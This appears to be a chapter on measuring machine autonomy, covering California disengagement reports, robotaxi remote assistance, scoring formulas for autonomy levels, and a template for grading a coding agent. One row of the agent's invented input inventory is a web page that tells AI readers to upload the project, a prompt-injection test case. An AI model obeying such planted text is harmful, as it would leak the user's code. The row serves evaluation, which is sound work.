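Consumer Watchdog's headline about driving without human intervention wrongly presents an average as a limit. If Nuro's disengagements had occurred at random at that average rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have had none.

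In the table, Zoox's cars appear three times as independent as Waymo's. Chance does not explain the gap. Although Zoox had only 20 disengagements, that count is consistent with a true rate of roughly one per 39,000 to 99,000 miles, while Waymo's range is about one per 17,000 to 22,000. But the gap may come from differences in the streets, the drivers or the reporting, and the table does not include the data needed to check.

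California's disengagement reports left out much of Waymo's driving, because companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than its test mileage. The reports also left out simulation, private roads and other states. Waymo's disengagement rate therefore covers only the driving it was still testing, which is probably the harder part of its work.

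Companies could also disagree about what to report. The committee's paper describes a disengagement as a deactivation that followed a detected failure or was needed for safety. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV wrote that companies had to report every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. A company that followed the narrow reading would report far fewer disengagements than one that followed the broad reading, even if their cars were identical.

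Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. Claims Journal (2020) noted that the companies questioned the value of the data, although it was the only standardised measure available to the American public. The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

### Choosing easier miles

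A company can improve its disengagement rate without improving its cars. Gyagenda and Roth (2023) point out in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* that it can keep disengagements low by choosing the test route, time of day, duration or weather. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

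Suppose a car needs help once every 50,000 miles on dry suburban streets in daylight, and once every 2,000 miles in a wet city centre at night. Over 100,000 miles split evenly between the two, it needs help 1 + 25 = 26 times, or once every 3,800 miles or so. If the company instead drives 95,000 miles in the suburbs and 5,000 in the city, the same car needs help 1.9 + 2.5 = 4.4 times on average, or once every 22,700 miles or so, which is about six times as far between interventions.

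A company's average can also fall because it takes on harder driving. Nuro's fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could mean that its cars got worse, that it moved to harder streets, or that it started reporting more cautiously.

A grader can avoid most of this by calculating a separate rate for each condition cell. The suburban and city rates in the example stay the same whichever mix the company drives. The reports described locations and conditions, but a single figure of miles per disengagement leaves out that information.

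### What California has changed

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced regulations, adopted by the state in April 2026, that abolish the disengagement reports. The DMV explained that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included operational decisions and conservative safety practices as well as real failures.

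Companies will now report these events instead, along with crashes and the miles they drive:

- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the car from driving reliably;
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely;
- hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, where the car slows by at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 m/s² for half a second or longer.

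For a grader, immobilisations are the most useful addition because a person had to help in each case. Companies must report them for commercial service as well as testing, and state how many minutes the car was stopped and whether several of their cars stopped at once. Hard braking indicates how the car responds to its surroundings, but involves no human input.

The rules still don't cover the most common kind of help. If a car stops, sends a question to a remote employee, gets an answer and drives on, it does not count as immobilised, because nobody has retrieved or driven it.

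### Remote assistance for robotaxis

California distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver performs part or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and may give it a new goal or task. Both supply real-time human input, though companies stress the difference, so the grader should count both and record them separately.

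Most American companies say they use only assistants. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo had never used remote driving on American roads. Its staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

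The Markey report is based on letters to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote on behalf of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, whose letter appears alongside Interiano's, replied that its figures change constantly, and that without standardisation such numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". This is a fair objection to ranking the companies but a weaker reason for publishing nothing, since they could publish their definitions along with their counts.

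Staffing figures give only an upper limit on how much human input a system uses. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants support over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so a ride can take up at most about 1.8 minutes of their time on average. If each request took 30 seconds, assistants who were busy for a quarter of their hours would handle nearly one request per ride, while assistants who were busy for 1% of their hours would handle one in about 28 rides. Both rates are consistent with everything Waymo has published.

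An average also doesn't show when many cars need help at the same time. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Seventy assistants may have been far too few that evening, even if they are enough on an ordinary one.

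Whether a vehicle needs remote help depends on the goal. Aurora says that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. In that case, the truck can avoid a crash without help but needs help to deliver its load. A company that describes remote assistance as optional is usually thinking of avoiding crashes, while its customers are paying for delivery.

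Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't fit these arrangements well. May Mobility's staff sometimes approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, which resembles step 5. But all seven companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice from a person, and the scale has no step at which the machine decides whether to accept a person's proposal.

Vehicles also do not always reject bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A grader should record that intervention as a joint failure of the car and the assistant, and should not credit the car with the decision.

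### Help that was needed and help that was given

Suppose two people supervise identical cars, one each, over 1,000 identical trips. In 20 of these trips, the car would fail without help.

| | Cautious supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Needed interventions made | 19 | 11 |
| Unneeded takeovers | 61 | 1 |
| Total in the log | 80 | 12 |
| Failures nobody prevented | 1 | 9 |

The inattentive supervisor's car looks nearly seven times as autonomous as the other if the grader counts only logged interventions. But both cars needed human input on 20 of every 1,000 trips, counting the necessary interventions and the failures that nobody prevented. A low intervention count is of little use unless the grader also has records of the crashes, wrong turns and abandoned trips from the same period.

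Supervisors tend to pay less attention as machines improve. Heikoop and colleagues expect driving automation to cause "out-of-the-loop" problems, in which a supervisor loses track of what is happening, and confusion about which mode the car is in. Suppose a software update cuts the number of times a car needs help from 100 to 50, but its supervisor, now more relaxed, catches 60% of them instead of 90%. The number of logged interventions falls from 90 to 30, so the car appears three times better. It is only twice as good, and the number of missed failures has risen from 10 to 20.

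To exclude unneeded takeovers, the grader has to work out what would have happened without each one. Engineers can replay the sensor log in a simulator and let the car continue on its own. Reviewers who don't know which company's car they are judging can then sort the takeovers into needed, unneeded and unclear. If they find 15 needed, 55 unneeded and 10 unclear, the grader should report between 15 and 25 needed takeovers. Simulated pedestrians may not behave like real ones, which is one reason for keeping the unclear group.

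To estimate how many needed interventions a supervisor misses, testers can plant situations in which the machine is certain to need help. Steinfeld and colleagues propose such tests, including a task that is impossible without human help in detecting objects, to check whether the person and the robot share control in the right way. If a supervisor steps in at 22 of 40 planted situations, or 55%, and makes 11 needed interventions in ordinary driving, the estimated number needed is 11 / 0.55 = 20. The correction works only if the planted situations are about as noticeable as the real ones.

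A machine can also inflate the count by asking for help it doesn't need. Steinfeld and colleagues suggest recording what share of requests come from the robot and how many interruptions the operator rates as non-critical. Together, these measures show whether a high count comes from a robot that asks for help too often or a supervisor who intervenes too often.

### Whether help is inversely proportional to tolerated uncertainty

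Antsaklis assumes that the measure of outside intervention a system needs, M_I, and the measure of uncertainty it can cope with, M_U, are inversely proportional. With the constant set to 1:

M_I × M_U = 1

If that were true, measuring either quantity would give the other. The level of autonomy L could then be calculated as the goals multiplied by the uncertainty, L = M_G × M_U, or as the goals divided by the interventions, L = M_G / M_I. Antsaklis tries both formulas on the SAE driving levels, with M_G fixed at 10 because the goal is always to drive as well as a person. One version defines M_I as 1 / M_U, so the two formulas must give the same result. Another version gives M_I more evenly spaced values.

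| SAE level | M_U | L from uncertainty | Alternative M_I | L from intervention | M_I × M_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 |

The product is no longer constant, and a level 4 car scores either 80 or 5 out of 100. Antsaklis acknowledges that the two sets of results differ. All these values are illustrative, so the table cannot show which set is right.

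Even in favourable cases, the help a machine needs does not seem to be inversely proportional to its tolerance. Suppose a machine meets 100 kinds of event equally often and needs one intervention for each event it can't handle. If it handles 50 kinds, it needs 50 interventions per 100 events. If it handles 90, it needs 10, whereas inverse proportion would predict about 28. If it handles 99, it needs 1, against a prediction of about 25. In this example, the help needed falls in a straight line to zero as tolerance rises.

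Outside such a model, interventions can even become more frequent as a system becomes more autonomous. Suppose a robotaxi makes 1,000 trips in dry weather with 5 interventions. After an update it can also drive in snow, and it makes 200 more trips in snow with 4 interventions. It now copes with more uncertainty, yet its total is 9 interventions in 1,200 trips, so its rate has risen from 5 to 7.5 per 1,000. Conversely, a company that parks its cars during storms can have a lower rate even though its cars handle fewer conditions.

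The formula also fails when M_I is 0. A washing machine that needs no help during its cycle would have an infinite tolerance for uncertainty. Antsaklis avoids this for cars by giving level 5 an M_I of 0.1 instead of 0.

Fewer interventions indicate more tolerance when two machines pursue the same goal in the same conditions, and equally attentive supervisors help whenever a machine would otherwise fail. Even then, the count doesn't show how much more tolerant one machine is than the other.

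## Turning the measurements into a ranking or a score

A grader can sometimes rank two machines without deciding how to weight inputs, conditions and human help. If one machine responds correctly to every input that the other does, works in every condition where the other works, and needs no more help in any of those conditions, it is at least as autonomous. If it also does better on any of these measures, it is more autonomous. This inclusion ranking follows directly from Formosa's account, but it leaves many pairs of machines unranked.

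Here are four fictional delivery robots with the same goal and performance threshold. Suppose for now that they also respond to the same inputs and need the same amount of help.

| Robot | Dry days | Dry nights | Wet days | Wet nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| B | Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| C | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| D | Works | Works | Works | Works |

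Robot D ranks highest and robot C lowest. A and B each work in a condition where the other fails, so the account doesn't determine which is more autonomous. Counting conditions doesn't determine it either, because the count depends on how the conditions are divided. A and B each work in two, but a grader who split dry nights into lit and unlit streets would count three for A and two for B.

Ranking by inclusion compares which items each system passes, not how many. A robot that passes 20 rows of an input inventory ranks above one that passes 18 only if those 18 are among the 20. Untested conditions can also prevent a ranking. If nobody had tested C on wet nights, the grader could no longer rank A above it, because C might work then.

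As the list of conditions grows, inclusion leaves a larger share of pairs unranked. Four conditions allow 16 different sets of abilities, and one set includes the other in 65 of the 120 possible pairs (54%). With ten conditions, the share of such pairs falls to 11%. Real machines are easier to rank than random sets, since a robot that copes with heavy rain nearly always copes with drizzle, but inclusion is still unlikely to put ten competing products in order.

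### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

To rank A against B, the grader must decide how much dry nights matter compared with wet days. A buyer would naturally weight each condition by its share of working hours. The table uses two invented cities as examples.

| City | Dry days | Dry nights | Wet days | Wet nights | A covers | B covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry city | 45% | 35% | 12% | 8% | 80% | 57% |
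| Rainy city | 30% | 15% | 35% | 20% | 45% | 65% |

A ranks first in the dry city and B in the rainy one, although the robots are the same in both cities. Dry days add equally to both scores, so A leads wherever dry nights take up more hours than wet days. A buyer who knows this can choose without calculating any percentages.

Weighting each condition by the hours it occurs suits somebody buying a robot for one city. A rescue service might give wet nights most of the weight, however rare they are, if that is when people most need help. No set of weights suits everybody, so any ranking that uses weights has to list them alongside it.

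D ranks first and C last whatever positive weights the grader chooses. This gives a test for any scoring method, which several published methods fail. A machine that gains an ability and loses none should never get a lower score.

### What "twice as autonomous" would require

Gyagenda and Roth sort methods of grading autonomy by the type of scale they produce. The type determines which claims a score can support.

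| Type of scale | Everyday example | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | X is ahead of Y |
| Interval | Temperature in degrees Celsius | The gap between X and Y is twice the gap between Y and Z |
| Ratio | Length in metres | X is twice Y |

An ordinal scale gives only an order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. 20 °C isn't twice as warm as 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. A ratio scale has a true zero, so a value that is twice another is still twice as large when the units change.

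Hours are on a ratio scale, so we can say that robot A can work 1.4 times as many hours as B in the dry city and 0.7 times as many in the rainy city. Because the ratio depends on the city, neither figure measures how much more autonomous A is.

Writing a formula doesn't put autonomy on a ratio scale. Gyagenda and Roth quote one for underwater vehicles:

α = C × (control bits / total message size)^−i × (contact time / mission time)^−j

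Here α is the vehicle's autonomy, and C, i and j are constants. Halving the contact time a vehicle needs, with everything else unchanged, doubles its score if j is 1 and quadruples it if j is 2. Unless there is a reason to prefer one exponent, a claim that one vehicle is "twice as autonomous" as another depends more on the choice of formula than on the vehicles.

### Multiplying goals by uncertainties

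Antsaklis's formula, which multiplies goals by uncertainties (L = M_G × M_U), gave SAE driving levels 1 to 5 scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The alternative calibration, based on interventions, gave 1.25, 1.67, 2.5, 5 and 100. Both put the levels in the same order, but almost all the ratios between the levels' scores differ.

| Comparison | Ratio of scores from uncertainties | Ratio of scores from interventions |
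|---|---|---|
| Level 2 to level 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Level 3 to level 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Level 4 to level 3 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Level 5 to level 4 | 1.25 | 20 |

The scores from uncertainties and the scores from interventions agree only on the order of the levels, which the SAE chart already gave. A level 2 car's uncertainty score is twice that of a level 1 car, but its intervention score is only a third higher. On the intervention scores, the level 4 car is the one that doubles the score of the level below. Each step adds 20 points to the uncertainty score, while the step from level 4 to level 5 adds 95 points to the intervention score and the three steps before it add less than 4 in total.

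The grader has to choose M_G and M_U, which is the hard part. Antsaklis writes that the measure of goals should reflect their importance, complexity and number, and the measure of uncertainties their size, frequency and number. Suppose a grader gives a thermostat 2 for goals and 10 for uncertainties, because it does an easy job almost anywhere, and gives a car that can drive only on one quiet road 10 for goals and 2 for uncertainties. Both score 20, so the product can't distinguish an easy job done in many conditions from a hard job done in few.

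Antsaklis also suggests entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, as a possible M_U. One way to apply this is to calculate the entropy of the mix of conditions a machine handles. A robot that works in 4 equally common conditions then scores 2 bits, and one that works in 16 scores 4 bits, so handling four times as many conditions only doubles the score.

A bigger problem is that learning something useful can lower the entropy. Suppose a robot handles two conditions that each take up 5% of the year, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The robot then learns to handle a third condition that takes up 80% of the year. Its working time now divides into shares of 1/18, 1/18 and 16/18, and the entropy falls to 0.61 bits. By this measure, the robot has become less autonomous, even though it can now work for 90% of the year instead of 10%.

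The product does not cause this failure. If M_G and M_U never fall when a system gains a goal or a condition, L can't fall either, so the formula is consistent with inclusion. A weighted count of condition cells, like the robots' share of hours, meets that requirement.

### Averaging over three axes

In the framework by Huang and colleagues, each of the three axes (mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence) has its own metrics. The metrics for mission complexity, for example, include the number of subtasks and the amount of collaboration. The score for each axis is a weighted average of its metric scores.

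To score a whole mission, the grader breaks it into subtasks, scores the lowest-level subtasks and averages upwards. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a subtask in which a vehicle moves to a standoff position during a reconnaissance mission. It scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The calculation divides by the number of metrics. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, would give 7.1. Under the published arithmetic, a subtask with a perfect 10 on both metrics would score 11 out of 10. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. For an average, they can add up to anything as long as the grader divides by their sum.

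Averaging the scores may not always be appropriate. A machine that scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour averages 5. Huang and colleagues use these two abilities as their example of when an average misleads. They recommend using the lower score, because a machine that perceives little can't support complex behaviour.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of slides by Huang, compares three ways of combining scores for mission complexity. The "serial" method adds up all the scores and rescales the total to run from 0 to 10. The "parallel" method takes the lowest score. The "hybrid" method, which appears in the slides only as a question, sorts the metrics into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, adds up the scores within each group, and takes the lowest total. The next table applies the three methods to an invented machine with two scores in each group.

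| Group | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | 8 and 2 | 5 |
| Orienting | 8 and 8 | 8 |
| Deciding | 9 and 7 | 8 |
| Acting | 8 and 6 | 7 |

The serial method gives 7, the parallel method 2 and the hybrid method 5. According to Huang's slides, a serial score of 7 may hide very poor latency, the delay before a machine reacts. The parallel method gives assurance but requires a lot of work from developers, who have to raise every score to raise the result.

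The method for combining scores should depend on how the abilities work together. If the task needs all of them, as driving needs both seeing and steering, the lowest score is the better guide. If one ability can replace another, as radar can partly replace a camera in fog, the lowest score rates the system too low.

Averaging scores also requires the steps between them to be equal, which they may not be. Suppose another machine scores 4 and 5 on the same two metrics as the machine with 2 and 8. Their averages are 4.5 and 5. If the grader had numbered the top step 6 instead of 8, the order of the steps would be the same, but the averages would be 4.5 and 4, and the machines would swap places. Ranking the machines by their lowest scores, 4 and 2, gives the same order after any such renumbering.

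### Overlapping axes and equal totals

The three axes in the framework overlap. A mission takes place in an environment, and Huang and colleagues had no settled rule for assigning a difficulty to one or the other. Suppose a rescue robot scores 4 for its mission, 4 for its environment and 5 for human independence, an average of 4.3. Smoke then fills the building. The grader raises the environment score to 7 because visibility is poor, and the mission score to 6 because identifying victims takes more processing. The average rises to 6. Counting the smoke only once, as part of the environment, would have given an average of 5.3.

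The working group also considered merging the mission and environment axes into one, which would change the ranking of some machines. A washing machine might score 1 for its mission, 1 for its environment and 10 for human independence. Its average would be 4 with three axes and 5.5 with the first two merged.

Huang and colleagues regard a single index as over-simplified and draw it greyed out in their diagram. They ask whether a designer should treat three very different machines as equivalent because their scores all add up to 15:

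| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 |

An appendix to the framework contains a simpler trial scheme, in which each axis gets 0 to 3 points and the total is the level. Ten combinations of points give level 6. One is 3 + 3 + 0, for a hard mission in a hard environment under remote control, so a machine that a person steers throughout would get the same level as one that scores 2 on every axis. Multiplying the points instead would give the remote-controlled machine 0.

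It is also an open question whether a system's level should be the average over all its missions, but an average would fail the inclusion test. A robot that performs missions at levels 8 and 6 averages 7. If it also learns an easy mission at level 1, its average falls to 5, and deleting the software for that mission would raise it back to 7.

### Seven drones

Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, applied the three axes to seven small drones. They tested endurance, flying through corridors and through openings such as doors, taking off and landing, and inspecting a room, and scored each test from 0 to 1. To combine a drone's n scores, they multiplied them together and took the nth root, which gives every test equal weight. Some drones missed tests, often because they were being repaired. The table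 shows three of the seven drones.

| Drone | Corridors | Openings | Take-off | Landing | Endurance | Room | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | – | 0.99 | 0.91 | – | – | 0.95 |
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| G | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Drone F ranked first and drone A fourth, although A beat F on both tests that F took. F ranked higher because it was in the repair shop during the hard tests, endurance and room. If A had missed them too, it would have scored a perfect 1.0. On take-off and landing alone, the only tests that all seven drones took, A and G tie for first and F comes third.

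The combined figure also doesn't measure independence from people. Donald and colleagues had no data on human independence, so they set it to the lowest level, full remote control, in every test. Their "autonomy score" therefore shows how well these drones fly with a pilot steering them.

### A level and a degree

Gyagenda and Roth avoid part of this problem by giving each machine two grades, a level and a degree. The level, from 0 to 4, depends on whether the machine has every capability the task requires and whether each is accurate and fast enough. A level 4 machine meets every requirement in every listed environment. A level 3 machine is fast enough in only some of them, and a level 2 machine is accurate enough in only some. The degree measures how far the machine exceeds the requirements.

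For each capability, reliability is the permitted variance of the errors divided by the actual variance. Gyagenda and Roth call the permitted response time divided by the actual response time "responsiveness", although it measures only speed. If a capability misses either requirement, its ratio counts as 0. For n capabilities, the degree is

degree = n² / Σ [1 / (reliability × speed)]

A machine that only just meets every requirement has a ratio of 1 for each capability and a degree equal to the number of capabilities. The lowest passing degree is 7 for a task with seven capabilities and 5 for a task with five, so degrees for different tasks are not comparable.

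Gyagenda and Roth's example has two invented vehicles and a world of motorways and towns. The table gives the motorway requirements, the vehicles' errors or success rates, and the product of reliability and speed for each capability.

| Capability | Required | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 1.40 m | 1.00 m | 0.15 m | 2.61 | 92.9 |
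| Position across the road | 0.57 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m | 4.81 | 15.4 |
| Heading | 1.5° | 1.0° | 0.3° | 3.00 | 26.7 |
| Speed along the road | 4.1 km/h | 2.0 km/h | 2.0 km/h | 5.60 | 4.48 |
| Speed across the road | 1.0 km/h | 0.7 km/h | 1.0 km/h | 2.72 | 1.07 |
| Object detection | 95% | 98% | 96% | 4.85 | 1.86 |
| Local path planning | 95% | 99% | 98% | 9.60 | 3.64 |

For position along the road, A's permitted error is 1.4 times its actual error. Variance is a squared quantity, so the reliability is 1.4² = 1.96. A updates its position 200 times a second and the requirement is 150, so the speed ratio is 1.33. Multiplying the two gives 1.96 × 1.33 = 2.61. For the two rows with success rates, the variance is p(1 − p). In object detection, the required variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and A's is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, so its reliability is 2.42. A also detects objects at twice the required rate,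 which gives 4.85.

The reciprocals of A's seven products add up to 1.780, and those of B's add up to 2.088. The degrees are therefore

A: 49 / 1.780 = 27.5

B: 49 / 2.088 = 23.5

In towns the permitted errors are smaller. B still meets every requirement, with a degree of 19.2. A fails three of the seven requirements. Its errors in heading and in position along the road are too large, and its error in position across the road is 0.30 m, against a limit of 0.29 m. A has the highest degree in the example, even though it is at level 2 and B is at level 4.

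A leads on motorways mainly because of one row, control of speed across the road. B only just meets the requirement there, and that row makes up 45% of B's sum. Reducing B's error from 1.0 to 0.7 km/h, to match A's, would raise B's degree from 23.5 to 30.4. Gyagenda and Roth also give a weighted version of the formula. If speed across the road had less than about 46% of the weight given to each of the other capabilities, B would score higher than A without any change to either vehicle.

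The formula is designed to limit the credit for doing very well in any one capability. B's error in position along the road is nearly seven times smaller than A's, but even a perfect result there would raise B's degree by only about 0.1. This precision helps B drive in towns, but the motorway degree gives B almost no credit for that. In a grade based on the range of conditions, extra accuracy matters when it lets the system work in another condition.

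The grader can include towns in the degree by giving A a 0 there and weighting each environment by its share of the driving. With equal shares, A scores 13.8 and B 21.3. A scores higher than B only if motorways make up more than 83% of the driving.

Gyagenda and Roth call the degree a ratio-scale measure, and call the level ordinal in one place and interval in another. Ordinal is the safer description of the level, since nothing suggests that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4. The degree has a zero, but its ratios depend on how error is measured. A is 17% ahead of B on motorways when the degree is calculated from squared errors, but would be only 3% ahead if it were calculated from standard deviations.

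A continuous score can also look more exact than it is, because it is only as accurate as the measurements behind it. Pittman writes that the continuous score proposed by Hrabia and colleagues (2015), which combines several dimensions of autonomy, is highly precise, but this limit applies to it too. Gyagenda and Roth give A's degree as the equivalent of 27.5245, although they list its error in position across the road as 0.3 m. Any error from 0.25 to 0.35 m rounds to 0.3, and this range alone moves the degree from 28.5 to 26.4.

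### The case for one number

People who buy, license or monitor machines often have to turn many measurements into a single decision, such as which delivery robot a city should buy. Donald and colleagues defend their combined score as useful to someone who wants to know which drone is likely to provide the most overall autonomy across many tests and environments. Without a published score, that person still has to weigh the tests, probably in a hurry and without writing the weights down, whereas a published formula lets other people see and criticize the weights.

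A number is also convenient for tracking a system over time. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* argues that existing charts can't follow an agent through its working life because they have only discrete steps, and it proposes a continuous score instead. An agent whose score rises slightly each month might stay on the same step of a chart for a year. But the score doesn't show whether the change is good. In a simulated supply chain, the link between autonomy and costs was weak, and higher autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain but harmed those near the customer.

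Finally, rules need cut-offs. A regulator could require extra testing above a certain score, but it could just as easily set a limit on each measurement, which would make it harder for a company to offset a bad result with a good one.

### The case for a profile

In an autonomy profile, a strong result on one measurement can't hide a weak result on another. Readers can also apply new weights to a profile, which they can't do with a finished score. This matters most when two machines have opposite strengths, as robots A and B do.

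Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, abandoned a single number because it mixed what a system does during a task with what it does while idle. The current version reports two separate averages, each from 0 to 5. The scale rates how far AI systems direct their own behaviour, not how well they cope without help, but the problem of combining scores is the same.

| System | Average during tasks | Average while idle |
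|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The top two agents are identical during tasks but far apart while idle. Siri is ahead of ChatGPT during tasks but behind it while idle, so a merged score would rank Siri above ChatGPT only if tasks had more than about 80% of the weight.

These ratings are weak evidence about the products. Presgraves was the only rater, relied on documentation for all four, and built the companion program that ranked first in the full comparison. Each average also combines seven dimensions whose steps may not be equal, so splitting the score in two still leaves the problem of how to weight the dimensions within each half.

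*A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency in living and artificial systems, argues that its metrics are meaningful only as a profile. A machine may score high on task skill and a living cell on keeping itself alive, and a total score would not help compare them.

Plotting scores as a profile doesn't prevent someone from combining them into a single total. *New Software Metrics for Evaluation and Comparison of Advanced Power Management Systems* (Foreman, Ragade and Graham, 2016) plots four scores on a radar graph, which has one arm for each score, and uses the area as the total. In its example, software that runs three turbines at a hydroelectric plant scores 100% for independence from the operator, 100% for handling faults, 75% for strategy and 75% for coordination, and its area is 3.0. That figure matches adding the scores in pairs and multiplying the sums, 200% × 150%. Under this rule,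 software with 100% on the first two and 0% on the others would score 0, while software with 50% on all four would score 1. The area therefore rewards balance, which a reader looking at the diagram may not notice.

### Putting a score under the profile

A grader can publish a score alongside the profile, as long as the score has a definite meaning. Suppose further tests show that, in the conditions where each delivery robot works, A completes 90% of its deliveries without help and B completes 98%. If orders arrive evenly through the working hours, multiplying each robot's percentage by the share of those hours in which it can work gives the share of a city's orders it can deliver unaided.

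| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which it works | Dry days, dry nights | Dry days, wet days |
| Deliveries completed without help in those conditions | 90% | 98% |
| Orders delivered unaided, dry city | 72% | 56% |
| Orders delivered unaided, rainy city | 41% | 64% |

The last two rows are on a ratio scale, because a robot that delivers twice the share of orders unaided delivers twice as many. They measure usefulness in a particular city, which is what the buyer wanted to know, but they don't show that A is 1.3 times as autonomous as B. If the buyer's weather forecast is uncertain, the grader should recalculate the scores for a wetter and a drier year and report whether the ranking changes. To score the robots for a third city, the grader needs only that city's split of hours, as long as somebody has tested the robots in its kinds of weather.

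## Grading a software agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do multi-step work with software tools. After a user reports a bug, the agent might search the project's files, edit two of them, run the tests, read an error message and try again. Grading it takes the same steps as grading a robotaxi, starting with the six-part template. Here is the template for a fictional agent that a company wants to use to fix bugs.

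| Item | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| System | One version of the language model, the program that controls it, its tools (file editor, command line, web browser) and any other models it passes work to, without the user |
| Goal | Fix the reported bug, so that tests the agent has not seen pass, and change nothing outside the project |
| Operating conditions | Four kinds of code base, tasks that take a skilled person from minutes to days, permission to edit files, run commands and read the web, but not to log in to other machines |
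| Real-time human input allowed | Answers, corrections and interruptions, all of which the grader counts |
| Performance threshold | At least 80% of bugs fixed without help |
| Period | One bug per run, with a limit of $20 on computing costs |

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it determines which tools it can use, how much of each result reaches it and when it has to stop, so the grade applies to the model and program together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests most of them inside its own controlling program, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Its results may not hold for a commercial product that runs the same model in a different program.

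A message the user sends during the task can count toward two of the measurements. The bug report only sets the goal. Suppose the user adds ten minutes later that the bug appears only on Windows. That message is an environmental input, and the agent should change its search. If the agent would have failed without it, the message is also an intervention, and the grader should record it as both.

### Inputs that are text

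The inventory for the coding agent has the same columns as the one for the thermostats. These results are invented too.

| Channel | Event | Required response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | Report blames the wrong file | Look in other files | Pass |
| User message | Report has two readings that need different fixes | Ask which one | Fail |
| File | Project rules forbid new libraries | Use the existing ones | Pass |
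| File | A colleague edits the same file during the run | Read it again before saving | Pass |
| Tool result | A test fails after the edit | Revise the edit | Pass |
| Error | The network times out | Try again | Pass |
| Error | A server denies access | Stop and report it | Fail |
| Web page | Instructions are for an older version of a library | Find the right version | Fail |
| Tool result | An old, harmless warning appears | No change | Fail |
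| Web page | Text tells AI readers to upload the project | No change | Pass |

The agent responds correctly to 5 of the 8 events that need a response (63%) and also responds to 1 of the 2 that need none.

This list is much less reliable than the thermostat's. A thermometer supplies one number, and the thermostat's goal divides the range of readings at two temperatures. Text has no such range. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, nobody could list the sensible ones. It helps to start a new row only where the required response changes, because a thousand ways of reporting the same bug then take up a single row. But the required response also depends on where the words came from. If the user writes "Delete the old log files", the agent should delete them, but it should do nothing if it finds the same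 sentence on a web page.

The grader can sample inputs instead of listing them all. Several hundred real bug reports, error messages and web pages, sorted by the response they require, make a reasonable first inventory. If 60 of 500 sampled inputs are each the only one of their kind, then by Good's method about 12% of future inputs will be of kinds not in the sample.

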